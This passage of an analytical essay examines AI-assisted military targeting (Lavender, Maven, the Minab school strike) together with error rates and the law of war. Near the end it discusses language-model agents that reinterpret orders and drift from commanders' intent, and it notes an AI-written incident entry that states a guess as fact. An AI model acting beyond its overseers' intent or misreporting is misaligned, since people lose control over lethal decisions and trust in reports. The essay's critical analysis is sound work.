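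That 90% is a precision, so if it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were not members of either group. If the military had checked 200 names, for example, the true precision could be anywhere from about 85% to 93%, which would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,500 non-members on the list. The 90% figure also depends on what the checkers counted as membership and whether they had information that Lavender hadn't used.

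Not everyone on the list was attacked, so 3,700 isn't a count of people killed by mistake. Strikes could also miss suspects who had been correctly identified. The officers said that a separate program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked suspects until they went home, where the military then bombed them. A suspect might have left again before the strike, and bombing his home endangered his family and neighbours.

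One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He felt that he added nothing as a human apart from "a stamp of approval". At that speed, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, which a team of ten could finish in three days. At ten minutes per name, it would take more than 6,000 hours. A different officer defended the practice by saying that in wartime a junior militant isn't worth so much labour and that the military had to accept some errors. This argument leaves out the harm to a man wrongly listed, so it makes sense only if the officer's time is all that is at stake.

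The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It describes the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

The two accounts conflict on whether software predicted who was a militant, but other parts of them could both be true. A database that cross-references intelligence could also score people by how closely they match known militants, and an army could call it an information tool while its officers treated the output as a list. The officer described what he did, which may have differed from what the directives required of analysts. The officers gave detailed testimony and some defended the system, so they are less likely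 to have invented their accounts to embarrass the army. Still, no outsider has examined the database, the sample or the records of approvals, so the figures of 37,000 names, 10% error and 20 seconds remain claims by anonymous witnesses.

In 2026 Haaretz obtained internal military documents on a third Israeli system, Server in the Sky, which is software that runs on computers inside Hermes drones. It detects and classifies targets in the drone's own video, determines whether to send the information to a headquarters or to troops, and hands a target over to another drone if the first loses sight of it. Haaretz reported that Israel used these capabilities extensively over Gaza and later over Iran. The software does much of the "find" and "track" work before an analyst sees anything, so a human reviewer may never learn what it did not send.

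### Ukraine

The 18th Airborne Corps sent troops to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That year, the United States used satellite intelligence and Maven to give Ukrainian forces the locations of Russian equipment. Maven's training images had come largely from deserts, but in Ukraine it had to work over fields, forests and snow, which may be one reason it needed frequent revision.

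Ukraine also has its own systems, including the Avengers platform and the attack drones described earlier. Image recognition is easier there than in Gaza in one respect, because a tank can be identified by its appearance and a member of Hamas at home cannot. But Russian crews use decoys and camouflage, and a model can mistake a wrecked vehicle for a working one. Independent error rates for the Ukrainian systems would be especially valuable, because their users see the results of strikes on drone video within minutes and could count the mistakes.

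## What is known about errors and civilian harm

Nobody outside the armed forces can yet say whether AI-assisted targeting has increased or reduced harm to civilians. Finding out would require knowing, for each strike, whether and how software helped choose the target, and whom the strike hurt. Monitoring groups try to establish whom strikes hurt, but armed forces almost never publish the software's role. The public evidence consists of one before-and-after comparison, from Somalia, and a few individual strikes.

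### Harm per strike and total harm

Claims about AI and civilian harm often mix up two quantities, which a simple formula connects:

total civilian deaths = number of strikes × deaths per strike

Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes a year and kills an average of 0.4 civilians per strike, 40 in total. It buys software that halves the deaths per strike to 0.2, but also finds targets so quickly that the air force now makes 500 strikes a year. It then kills 100 civilians a year, 2.5 times as many as before, even though the seller can truthfully claim that each strike is twice as safe. To keep the total at 40, the software would have had to cut deaths per strike by 80%.

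Which quantity matters more depends on what the extra strikes achieve. They may save more people than the additional 60 they kill if they end the war a year sooner, but those deaths achieve very little if the strikes hit junior militants whom the air force used to ignore. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) warns that efficient targeting could lead decision-makers to order more strikes, including where civilians are at risk.

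Deaths per strike can also fall without anyone taking more care. If the air force keeps making its original 100 strikes in towns and adds 400 on empty desert radar sites, the average drops from 0.4 to 0.08, but people in the towns are in as much danger as before. A fair comparison therefore has to match strikes by place and kind of target.

### Strikes in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's image recognition arrived there. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, published the study with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. Manson had reported that the software reached Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces, in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. The figures in the first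 three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

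Most of the increase in deaths, about 35 of the 54, comes from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 or so additional deaths reflect more deaths per strike, which one or two especially deadly strikes could explain.

The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could also be due to chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap that large would appear roughly one time in four.

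The main rival explanation is that the rules for strikes changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed Obama-era rules that required near certainty before a strike, including near certainty that it would not harm civilians. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon moved the authority to approve strikes from the White House to lower levels of command. Shabibi also cites these changes, along with greater use of private contractors.

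Looser rules could easily raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, and both rose in the data. The new rules also covered about nine months of the "before" period, so the study doesn't cleanly compare old rules with new ones either. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived would test the software better, but it would leave few strikes to count.

According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, an investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 air operations. It also linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept. But the investigators used Airwars data too, so this is not independent confirmation.

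It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven in Somalia. Kraus says special operators there found the software useless at first and disconnected it. They later found it somewhat helpful for spotting people and vehicles, though more than half of its detections were wrong. The official strike counts are consistent with slow adoption. *U.S. Africa Command commander-directed review reveals civilian casualties* lists 35 airstrikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in 2019 by April, so the fastest growth came more than a year after the software arrived. Operators may have learned to use it by then, or something else may have driven the increase.

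The military's own investigation blamed human error for at least one strike from the later period, in which an American drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter in April 2018. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reports that the secret inquiry cleared the team responsible, even though it attributed the attack to faulty intelligence and to rushed, imprecise targeting by team members who considered themselves inexperienced.

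The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from late 2025, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only reports that Airwars rated as fair or that American forces confirmed. Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 for four years alone. Presumably he included weaker reports, or Airwars has since revised its records.

American forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, which is probably far too few. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document in which US Africa Command (AFRICOM) judged only two of 14 allegations from 2018 credible, and found signs that the command may have counted every man of military age as a combatant. Dave DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that AFRICOM has published no casualty estimates since last year. Anyone repeating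 the study for those 104 strikes will have to rely almost entirely on local reports.

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the data support this. They don't show that Maven increased harm, though the title of his version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), could easily give readers that impression. He accepts that other factors contributed to the rise in deaths and that establishing the role of AI is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

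The study contains no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Shabibi that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the part of the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny gives no figures. The statement is also mostly about a later system, because Palantir's Maven platform didn't exist yet when the image recognition reached Somalia.

### Two strikes with a possible link to Maven

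In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

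If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road but couldn't identify who was inside. It improved the "find" step of the kill chain, and people then attacked without properly completing the "fix" step. Better detection can therefore lead to more civilian deaths if the later checks stay weak.

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three people at an American base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's image recognition had helped identify the night's targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The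 Independent, linked her statement to his death.

The military accepts that it killed the student. In late 2024 it reported that two civilian deaths from the strike were "more likely than not", according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an Independent article reposted by Newswav. His family received a letter of condolence dated January 2025, and a Pentagon report in July 2025 confirmed the death of one man.

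Central Command gave Airwars two incompatible answers about whether AI was used in this strike. A spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI at any point in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. If the command can't tell which strikes used AI, it can't rule out that this one did.

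Al-Rawi may well be the first civilian whom a military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike, but there is no evidence that an AI error killed him. The missile seems to have hit the car it was aimed at. Maven could have identified the car correctly, in which case the mistake was in judging who was near it. It could also have misidentified the car or played no part in identifying it.

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that none examined the technology used to choose the target. This would be fairly easy to fix, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already has a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. If that label stayed with a target's file until after the strike, investigators could at least tell which strikes used AI.

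### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a missile that Iran doesn't have.

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, put the toll at 156 or more, including at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents who were trying to get their children out, according to Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*.

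Iranian media have reported two different death tolls for the Minab school strike. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites Iran's Press TV for 168 deaths, including 123 children. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites Iranian state media for the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers. Someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Since Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry also gives 123 children, a total somewhat below 170 seems most likely.

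The school had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall was built between the school and the rest of the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). By 2018, the images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

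An American analyst noticed and recorded the changes at the building in 2019. But Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the analyst used a system that wasn't connected to the main database for developing targets. Analysts looked at the building again in later years, but nobody updated that database.

Most of what the public knows about the hours before the strike comes from anonymous officials who spoke to CNN in July and Bloomberg in September. Newspapers in several countries have repeated the two accounts, so a dozen articles may all draw on the same two sets of interviews.

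CNN's sources said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had displayed alerts that the intelligence needed rechecking, and that commanders in a hurry disregarded the alerts. Much of the data for the opening targets was over ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and hadn't reached many of the fixed sites. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

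Bloomberg's sources described a series of preventable lapses, which Zee News summarises in *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare proposed target lists, but with Maven they did much of that work in minutes. Some staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify old or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't do. Nobody from the civilian harm team reviewed the site.

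The two accounts seem to conflict, because CNN describes warnings that officers ignored and Bloomberg describes staff waiting for warnings that never came. The accounts may be about different programs. Alternatively, an alert about old data may have appeared on so many records that it no longer helped anyone pick out the dangerous ones, and there may have been no alert about the football pitch at this particular building.

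Outdated data is the best-supported cause, because Amnesty's satellite evidence doesn't depend on anonymous officials. Human error is also well supported. People didn't update the record, they set aside the alerts, and they sent no one to check the site. The UN mission also cited the failure to take feasible precautions to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the mission's work.

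The evidence against AI is that people trusted it to make a check that it didn't make. In Bloomberg's account, staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was good. The aircraft experiments, in which participants accepted wrong advice, didn't test this kind of automation bias. Maven may also have contributed by making such a fast campaign possible. But the administration ordered the overwhelming assault, and nobody has shown how many targets the staff would have approved without the software.

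No published evidence shows that an image-recognition or language model labelled the school as a military site, or that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. That reasonably answers the claim that its software made an error, but not the claim that users misunderstood what the software could do.

Some people blamed a model long before there was evidence about its role. A week after the strike, Sukhareva (2026) argued in *Did AI Misidentify the Minab School?* that AI misclassification was plausible, citing the number of targets and her own experiment with Claude and satellite images. Such an experiment can show that a model could make this mistake, but not that a model made it in this strike.

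By 13 March, the OECD's incident database included an entry titled *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), which stated as fact that Maven's recommendations had contributed to the attack. An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD warns that such entries don't represent its official views. Researchers who count incidents from such databases could treat a guess as a confirmed case.

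The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but has not published its findings. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the investigation's report had been nearly finished for months and that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the 3 November elections. Mehr reported that the Pentagon was still saying in November that it was investigating. Iran has since begun legal action in the United States and four European countries. If a court in any of these countries orders the Pentagon to release Maven's logs, the logs could show which records the staff opened and for how long.

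### Evidence that AI makes strikes more precise

The best evidence that software improves precision comes from cases in which it noticed something people had missed. Kraus describes an American raid in which one of Maven's algorithms spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. A program that can find a hidden fighter could presumably also find a child behind a wall. But the same ability exposed Barakat's vehicle at Barisha, so it protects civilians only if someone uses it to look for them.

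These are also individual successes, and the published error rates are much less favourable. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book puts the accuracy of the first Maven models below 30% in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. In later figures, Maven was still less accurate than human analysts (60% against 84%), although one member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

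An American drone killed ten Afghan civilians in Kabul in 2021. Another member of the team claimed that they would have lived if the military had put Maven on its drones sooner. For that to be true, the software would have had to recognise them as civilians or show that the suspicion against them was wrong, and the crew would have had to believe it. Kraus reports no test of the claim. He finds it easy to see how AI could save lives by spotting civilians quickly, but calls its overall effect on civilian deaths unclear.

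After the Minab strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that search a target's underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons not to strike. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. This use of AI is promising because evidence that the building was a school existed, but the people who needed it didn't have it. However, it is hard to judge how well the tools work without knowing how many anomalies they missed and how many of their findings were false alarms.

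The Pentagon could use past strikes to test how well software flags mistaken ones. It has investigated more than a thousand reports of civilian harm, so it could mix the files of strikes now known to be mistaken with files of strikes that hit the right target, remove everything dated after the decision to strike, and see which ones the software flags. If 50 of 1,000 strikes were mistaken, and the software flagged 60% of those and 10% of the others, it would catch 30 mistakes and raise 95 false alarms. At ten minutes per file, ten people could review all 125 in about two hours.

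## The legal and moral arguments

The records of harm are too limited to show whether AI models make targeting safer for civilians, and so the dispute is largely about law and morality. Some of the arguments would hold however accurate the models became, while others depend on facts that armed forces could measure.

### The case for using models

Michael Schmitt, who teaches the law of war at West Point, defends the idea behind Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024). He argues that overlooked or misrouted intelligence can contribute a lot to mistaken strikes. Software that gathers everything known about a building may find the one report that families have moved in. If fighters use only part of the building, knowing which part may let planners choose a weapon that spares the rest.

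Schmitt also thinks it "at least arguable" that an army with such a system would sometimes break the law by not using it. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and skipping a one-minute search that might reveal a school is hard to excuse. This argument seems right for searches for reasons not to strike. But it doesn't oblige an army to let software propose targets, because the army doesn't have to verify someone it wasn't planning to attack.

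Schmitt's defence depends on how the systems work, and he says he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel used them. He took Lavender to be a searchable database. If it scored people by their likeness to known militants, as the Israeli officers said, it did more than collect information. Schmitt answers the claim that officers spent 20 seconds on each name by pointing out that this review was one of many steps. That is a good answer if a later step rechecked whether the man was a fighter, but not if the later steps covered only timing and weapons, because then the 20-second review was the only check on his status.

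The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war, accepts some of this. In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC suggests tools that track where civilians are and warn troops about them, or that recognise the emblems on hospitals. It also accepts that careful use of AI could help commanders obey the law. But on its *Frequently asked questions* page, it is more pessimistic about how these technologies have been used so far, and says they often increase risks to civilians.

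Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that David Deptula, a retired U.S. Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be much use in a faster, larger war against a country like China. Modirzadeh (2025) found related thinking among American and allied military lawyers preparing for such a war, who want to keep the law of war, but on terms they consider credible and feasible in a fight for survival.

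The moral version of this argument is strongest for a country under invasion. A launcher may keep firing at the country's cities until it is destroyed, so every hour spent checking the target can lead to more civilian deaths. But the law of war binds defenders and aggressors equally, and a hasty strike may kill the defender's own citizens in an occupied town. The argument is also much stronger for a launcher that is about to fire than for a junior militant asleep at home.

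People also make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after staff mistook it for a different building. Wolf mentions this case in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) and sees no intrinsic reason why people should make more targeting mistakes with AI assistance than without it.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, reply that machines shouldn't be compared with people, because the two produce the result together. They are right that armies should measure the joint result. Nobody has published a fair test showing that analysts with a model make fewer mistakes than analysts without one. But if a test did show this, and the army didn't use the time saved to strike more targets, it would be hard to oppose the model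 on the ground that it endangers civilians.

### The case against

Woodcock and Dorsey mainly object that speed and volume leave too little time for verification. When a system produces thousands of suggestions, the people reviewing them increasingly approve its output instead of examining the intelligence behind it. They defend the delays that armies want to remove, because officers use that time to verify and question the intelligence and get legal advice. They also fear that once rapid decisions become normal, lawyers will judge what is "reasonable" by that norm, and the law will become looser without anyone amending it.

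Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) makes a good argument that an army can't use a shortage of time as an excuse if it deliberately shortened the time for checking. Unlike a unit under fire, a staff that lets software propose ten times as many targets without adding people to check them has chosen to be short of time. The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which means purposely slowing down at certain points to deliberate.

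Others object that lists built on association treat people as data points. According to press reports cited by Wolf, the signs Israel used to pick out possible militants included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Civilians in a war zone also change phones and addresses, because they lose their phones and flee their homes. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026), of the campaign group Article 36, want states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are international rules, partly to uphold human dignity.

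All identification relies on signs. Wolf points out that even a uniform is only a sign, since a soldier is a lawful target for belonging to the enemy's forces, not for what he wears. But soldiers wear uniforms partly to show what they are, and armies can punish those who don't. Someone whose cousin adds him to a group chat has not chosen to identify himself as a fighter. The objection is therefore strong against signs that innocent people often show, but much weaker against inference in general.

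A third objection is that decision-makers grow distant from killing. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, calls this "a moral line" and warns that talk of thresholds and acceptable risk can hide what people are deciding. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* traces a similar principle to the American army's Lieber Code of 1863. It argues that war must remain the act of a morally responsible person who can account for their actions.

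This objection doesn't depend on how accurate the software is. If using the software led to five civilian deaths where unaided officers would have killed ten, someone who rejected it on principle would have to accept five more deaths. Some people would accept that, but the civilians at risk might not. The ICRC contributor is also writing about autonomous weapons, whereas with decision support a person still decides. The objection therefore applies to decision support mainly when approval has become a formality. Missile crews have long killed people they never saw, but an officer who approves a name without knowing why it is on the list is removed from the reasons for the killing as well as from the person killed.

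### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are military objectives and not civilians or civilian objects. The United States and Israel haven't joined the treaty, but Wolf thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which binds every state.

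The phrase "those who plan or decide" seems to refer to people. Articles of War's *Deciding with AI Systems* lists it among the few phrases in the law of war that imply a human decision-maker. Some lawyers disagree and think the treaty article requires a certain analysis, which software might one day perform just as well. The ICRC holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful, though they may use tools to do so.

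Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians:

1. deciding which groups or kinds of object are lawful targets
2. choosing whether people, software or both will sort potential targets
3. choosing the signs to sort them by
4. sorting each person or object
5. identifying and locating the ones selected

His reason is that care at one stage is useless if the next is careless. Suppose a staff correctly establishes that a factory makes weapons, then orders the pilot to bomb from such a high altitude that he hits a similar-looking civilian factory instead. By the same reasoning, an army can't leave all the checking to the officer at the end of the process. If it decided months earlier to treat frequent changes of phone as a sign of militancy, it should have tested that decision too.

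"Feasible" usually means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, such as delay, the need for extra staff or the escape of enemy fighters.

Suppose a slower method would halve the number of civilians on a target list of 1,000 names. It would remove 100 civilians if the list contained 200, but only five if it contained 10, so the same delay could be compulsory in the first case and optional in the second. An army can't tell which case it is in unless it knows how many of its names are wrong, so Wolf's first precaution is to find that number.

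A drawback of Wolf's reading is that the army, which has the burden of checking, also weighs that burden against the harm that mistakes do to civilians. But Wolf also says that if a method is wrong extremely often and reviewers don't correct it, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which is illegal however much the army would save.

The quality of a check matters as much as whether there is one. According to the Israeli officers, the only check on Lavender's suggestions was to confirm that the target was male, since the armed groups had no known female operatives. This could catch only women who had been listed by mistake. If Lavender had already learned to associate militants with men, nearly all the civilians on its list would have been men too, and the check would have removed almost nobody. Asking whether the suspect still had the phone that incriminated him would probably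 have been more useful.

### When nobody can inspect the reasoning

The law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time, not by the result alone. Nasu (2025) notes in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* that a rocket attack that destroys civilian housing isn't always indiscriminate, let alone a war crime. Schmitt describes the standard as "reasonable grounds to believe" that the target is lawful.

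An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, gives a hypothetical example. At 2:47 a.m. an Australian commander receives a recommendation to strike from an ally's AI model, with a confidence of 0.94. Intelligence staff the commander has never met spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The strike goes well, but the article attributes this to luck, because published Australian doctrine doesn't yet set the standard the commander should have applied.

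Commanders already rely on evidence whose origins they can't fully examine. An informant may refuse to explain how he knows something, but his handler can say how often he has been right before, and drone footage may confirm part of his account. Commanders could gain some trust in a model in the same way, even if nobody can inspect its reasoning. They would need to know how often it had been right about similar targets in similar conditions, how old its information was, and whether any independent evidence supported its answer.

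A score of 0.94 does not meet that standard on its own. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that a model that does acceptably on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently when a hurried targeting staff uses it. Without tests under those conditions, a state can't establish that the system reliably supports the checks the law requires. The ICRC wants users to be able to see how the system weighed its data and how current the data are. A language model's written reasons may not show this, because they don't necessarily describe what produced the answer. The ICRC also says a model's output must never be the only basis for a legal decision.

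The Cove's article proposes five questions for the legal officer, rightly beginning with whether the available verification shows that the target is lawful "independent of the AI". But asking five questions in thirty seconds can work only if the staff have already answered most of them. If they haven't, and the target can be found again later, a reasonable commander should usually wait. When a launcher is about to fire on a town, less checking is feasible, but the commander still needs reasonable grounds to believe it is a launcher.

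### How much doubt is too much

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether the person is one. Article 52 requires them, when in doubt, to presume that a house, school or other normally civilian place isn't being used for military action.

Neither article gives a percentage, and Wolf asks what probability is enough but doesn't settle the question. If the slightest doubt ruled out an attack, nobody could ever attack, because certainty is impossible. If 51% were enough, an army could lawfully bomb everyone on a list even if nearly half of them were civilians. Schmitt's "reasonable grounds" must lie somewhere in between. He says the amount of checking needed depends on the target, since staff can verify a rocket launcher very quickly but need to do far more for a suspected fighter who isn't fighting at the time.

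The earlier formula for when to act, which compares the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one, is therefore incomplete. A commander who badly wants to kill someone could set the benefit so high that the formula allows a strike at 20% confidence. The law forbids that strike because a 20% chance that a man is a fighter leaves doubt about whether he is a civilian.

An army that sets the cut-off score for a target list also decides how much doubt to accept. Suppose a strict cut-off selects 500 fighters and 5 civilians, so 99% of the names are correct. A looser one selects 900 fighters and 300 civilians, so 75% are correct. The looser cut-off adds 400 fighters and 295 civilians, so only 58% of the added names are fighters. The presumption of civilian status protects each person separately, so the average for the whole list can't justify attacking the people near the cut-off. Lawyers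 should therefore help choose the cut-off, even though it looks like a technical setting.

Staff may also be unsure whether the model works where the army is using it. Suppose it gives a 94% chance that a man is a fighter, and staff think there is an 80% chance that its scores are reliable in this district. If they aren't reliable, the man is no more likely to be a fighter than any other adult there, say 2%. The overall chance that he is a fighter is then 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 76%, though the screen would still show 94%.

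### People and objects

A tank is a military objective wherever it is, while most other objects become one only through their use. A person can be a lawful target because he belongs to an armed force or takes a direct part in the fighting, and neither is necessarily visible. He can quickly stop being a lawful target by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight.

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because they risk illegal attacks and because it finds them ethically unacceptable. It would allow some that target objects, but only objects that are military by nature, and with limits on where, for how long and how often the weapon could strike. For decision support, it says that AI must not produce target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention.

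Finding a person from data also involves an extra step. Wolf observes that soldiers who meet someone in person usually have to answer only one question, either whether he belongs to the enemy or whether he is the individual they want. With a system like Lavender, staff first decide from records that a man is a militant, then have to find that particular man. They can be right that he is a militant and still attack the wrong person, for example because his brother is carrying his phone.

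Objects can also be hard to judge, because a building's use can change while its record stays the same, as happened at the Minab school. The ICRC article *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) argues that the protection of civilian infrastructure depends less on how well the technology performs than on legal discipline, transparency and human judgement. This is plausible for bridges and power stations, because a program can identify them perfectly without showing whether the enemy is using them.

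In practice, an attack on an object is often also an attack on people. Some of the buildings Gospel recommends are homes. Wolf notes that attacking suspects at home, as Israel reportedly did, seems to maximise the harm to others instead of reducing it. Perfect identification wouldn't solve this problem, because Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to minimise incidental harm.

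### Who answers for a mistake

A state is responsible for illegal attacks by its armed forces, and Schmitt adds that this holds even if its soldiers exceeded their orders. A state therefore can't escape responsibility by blaming a model or the company that sold it. The ICRC says that the humans who use a system must comply with the law and remain accountable for their decisions.

Punishing an individual for a mistaken strike is harder when several people contributed to it. Suppose a data team never updates a record and an engineer leaves its date off the screen. An analyst assumes the software would have flagged old data, a lawyer reads only the summary, and a commander approves the strike. Each can point to somebody else who should have caught the mistake. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI doesn't remove legal responsibility, but they expect AI will make it harder to trace who knew what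 and why each person made their decision.

Armies had this problem long before AI, but a model makes it worse. Investigators can't question a model about its reasons as they would a witness, and the army may have replaced it with a new version by the time they arrive.

Much of the law depends on what commanders knew or should have known. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that this could make commanders responsible when their own organisation had long known that its records were out of date. The same reasoning should apply to a model's error rate. If a test shows that one name in ten is wrong, a commander can't later claim that the mistakes were unforeseeable. An army may therefore prefer not to run the test. Under Wolf's interpretation of Article 57, however, failing to measure the error rate could itself be a breach.

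Better records would also help. The Cove's article suggests that after every strike based on an AI recommendation, the unit should record which model it used, the stated confidence, the evidence that confirmed the target and any concerns about the training data. The ICRC wants armies to review how each system performed and to stop using any system with a serious problem until they have fixed it. Neither measure guarantees that anyone will be punished, and perhaps nobody should be if everyone acted reasonably. But the families of the dead would have a better chance of learning what happened, and a state can compensate them without finding anyone guilty.

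### "The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?"

Many of these positions assume that a person can exercise real judgement over what a model produces. Jovana Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that this will be impossible with some systems. She is concerned with agents built on language models, which can search databases or direct drones by themselves until they reach a goal.

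Davidovic gives the example of a commander who says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks the system to work out which. An agent could compare camera footage, notice a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and send another drone to look. She compares this with Lattice, a command platform made by the American company Anduril, but says there is no public evidence that Lattice uses such agents. Her argument is therefore largely about systems that armies are planning or building.

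She starts with the features that make agents useful, and argues that each moves a decision from people to software:

- *Initiative*: the agent decides when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person.
- *Interpretation*: it decides what conflicting reports mean, and also what its own instructions mean.
- *Goal-directed behaviour*: it turns an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals, and may change them as events unfold. The result may no longer match what the commander intended.
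- *Dynamic memory*: it treats new evidence differently because of what it has seen before. If it handles two similar cases differently, an observer can't easily tell whether it knew something or made a mistake.

Davidovic argues that people want human judgement in the kill chain for various reasons, including safety, responsibility and dignity. Each of these reasons requires human judgement to be at least part of what explains and justifies what happened. An army's choice of target depends largely on how the data is combined and analysed. If an agent does that work, human judgement no longer explains the choice in any substantial way. Davidovic concludes that armies can't justifiably use these agents to combine data or manage battles where lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future.

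The first of three objections she considers is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. She replies that the agent keeps changing its plans, so the outcome may be too far from what its developers or commanders intended.

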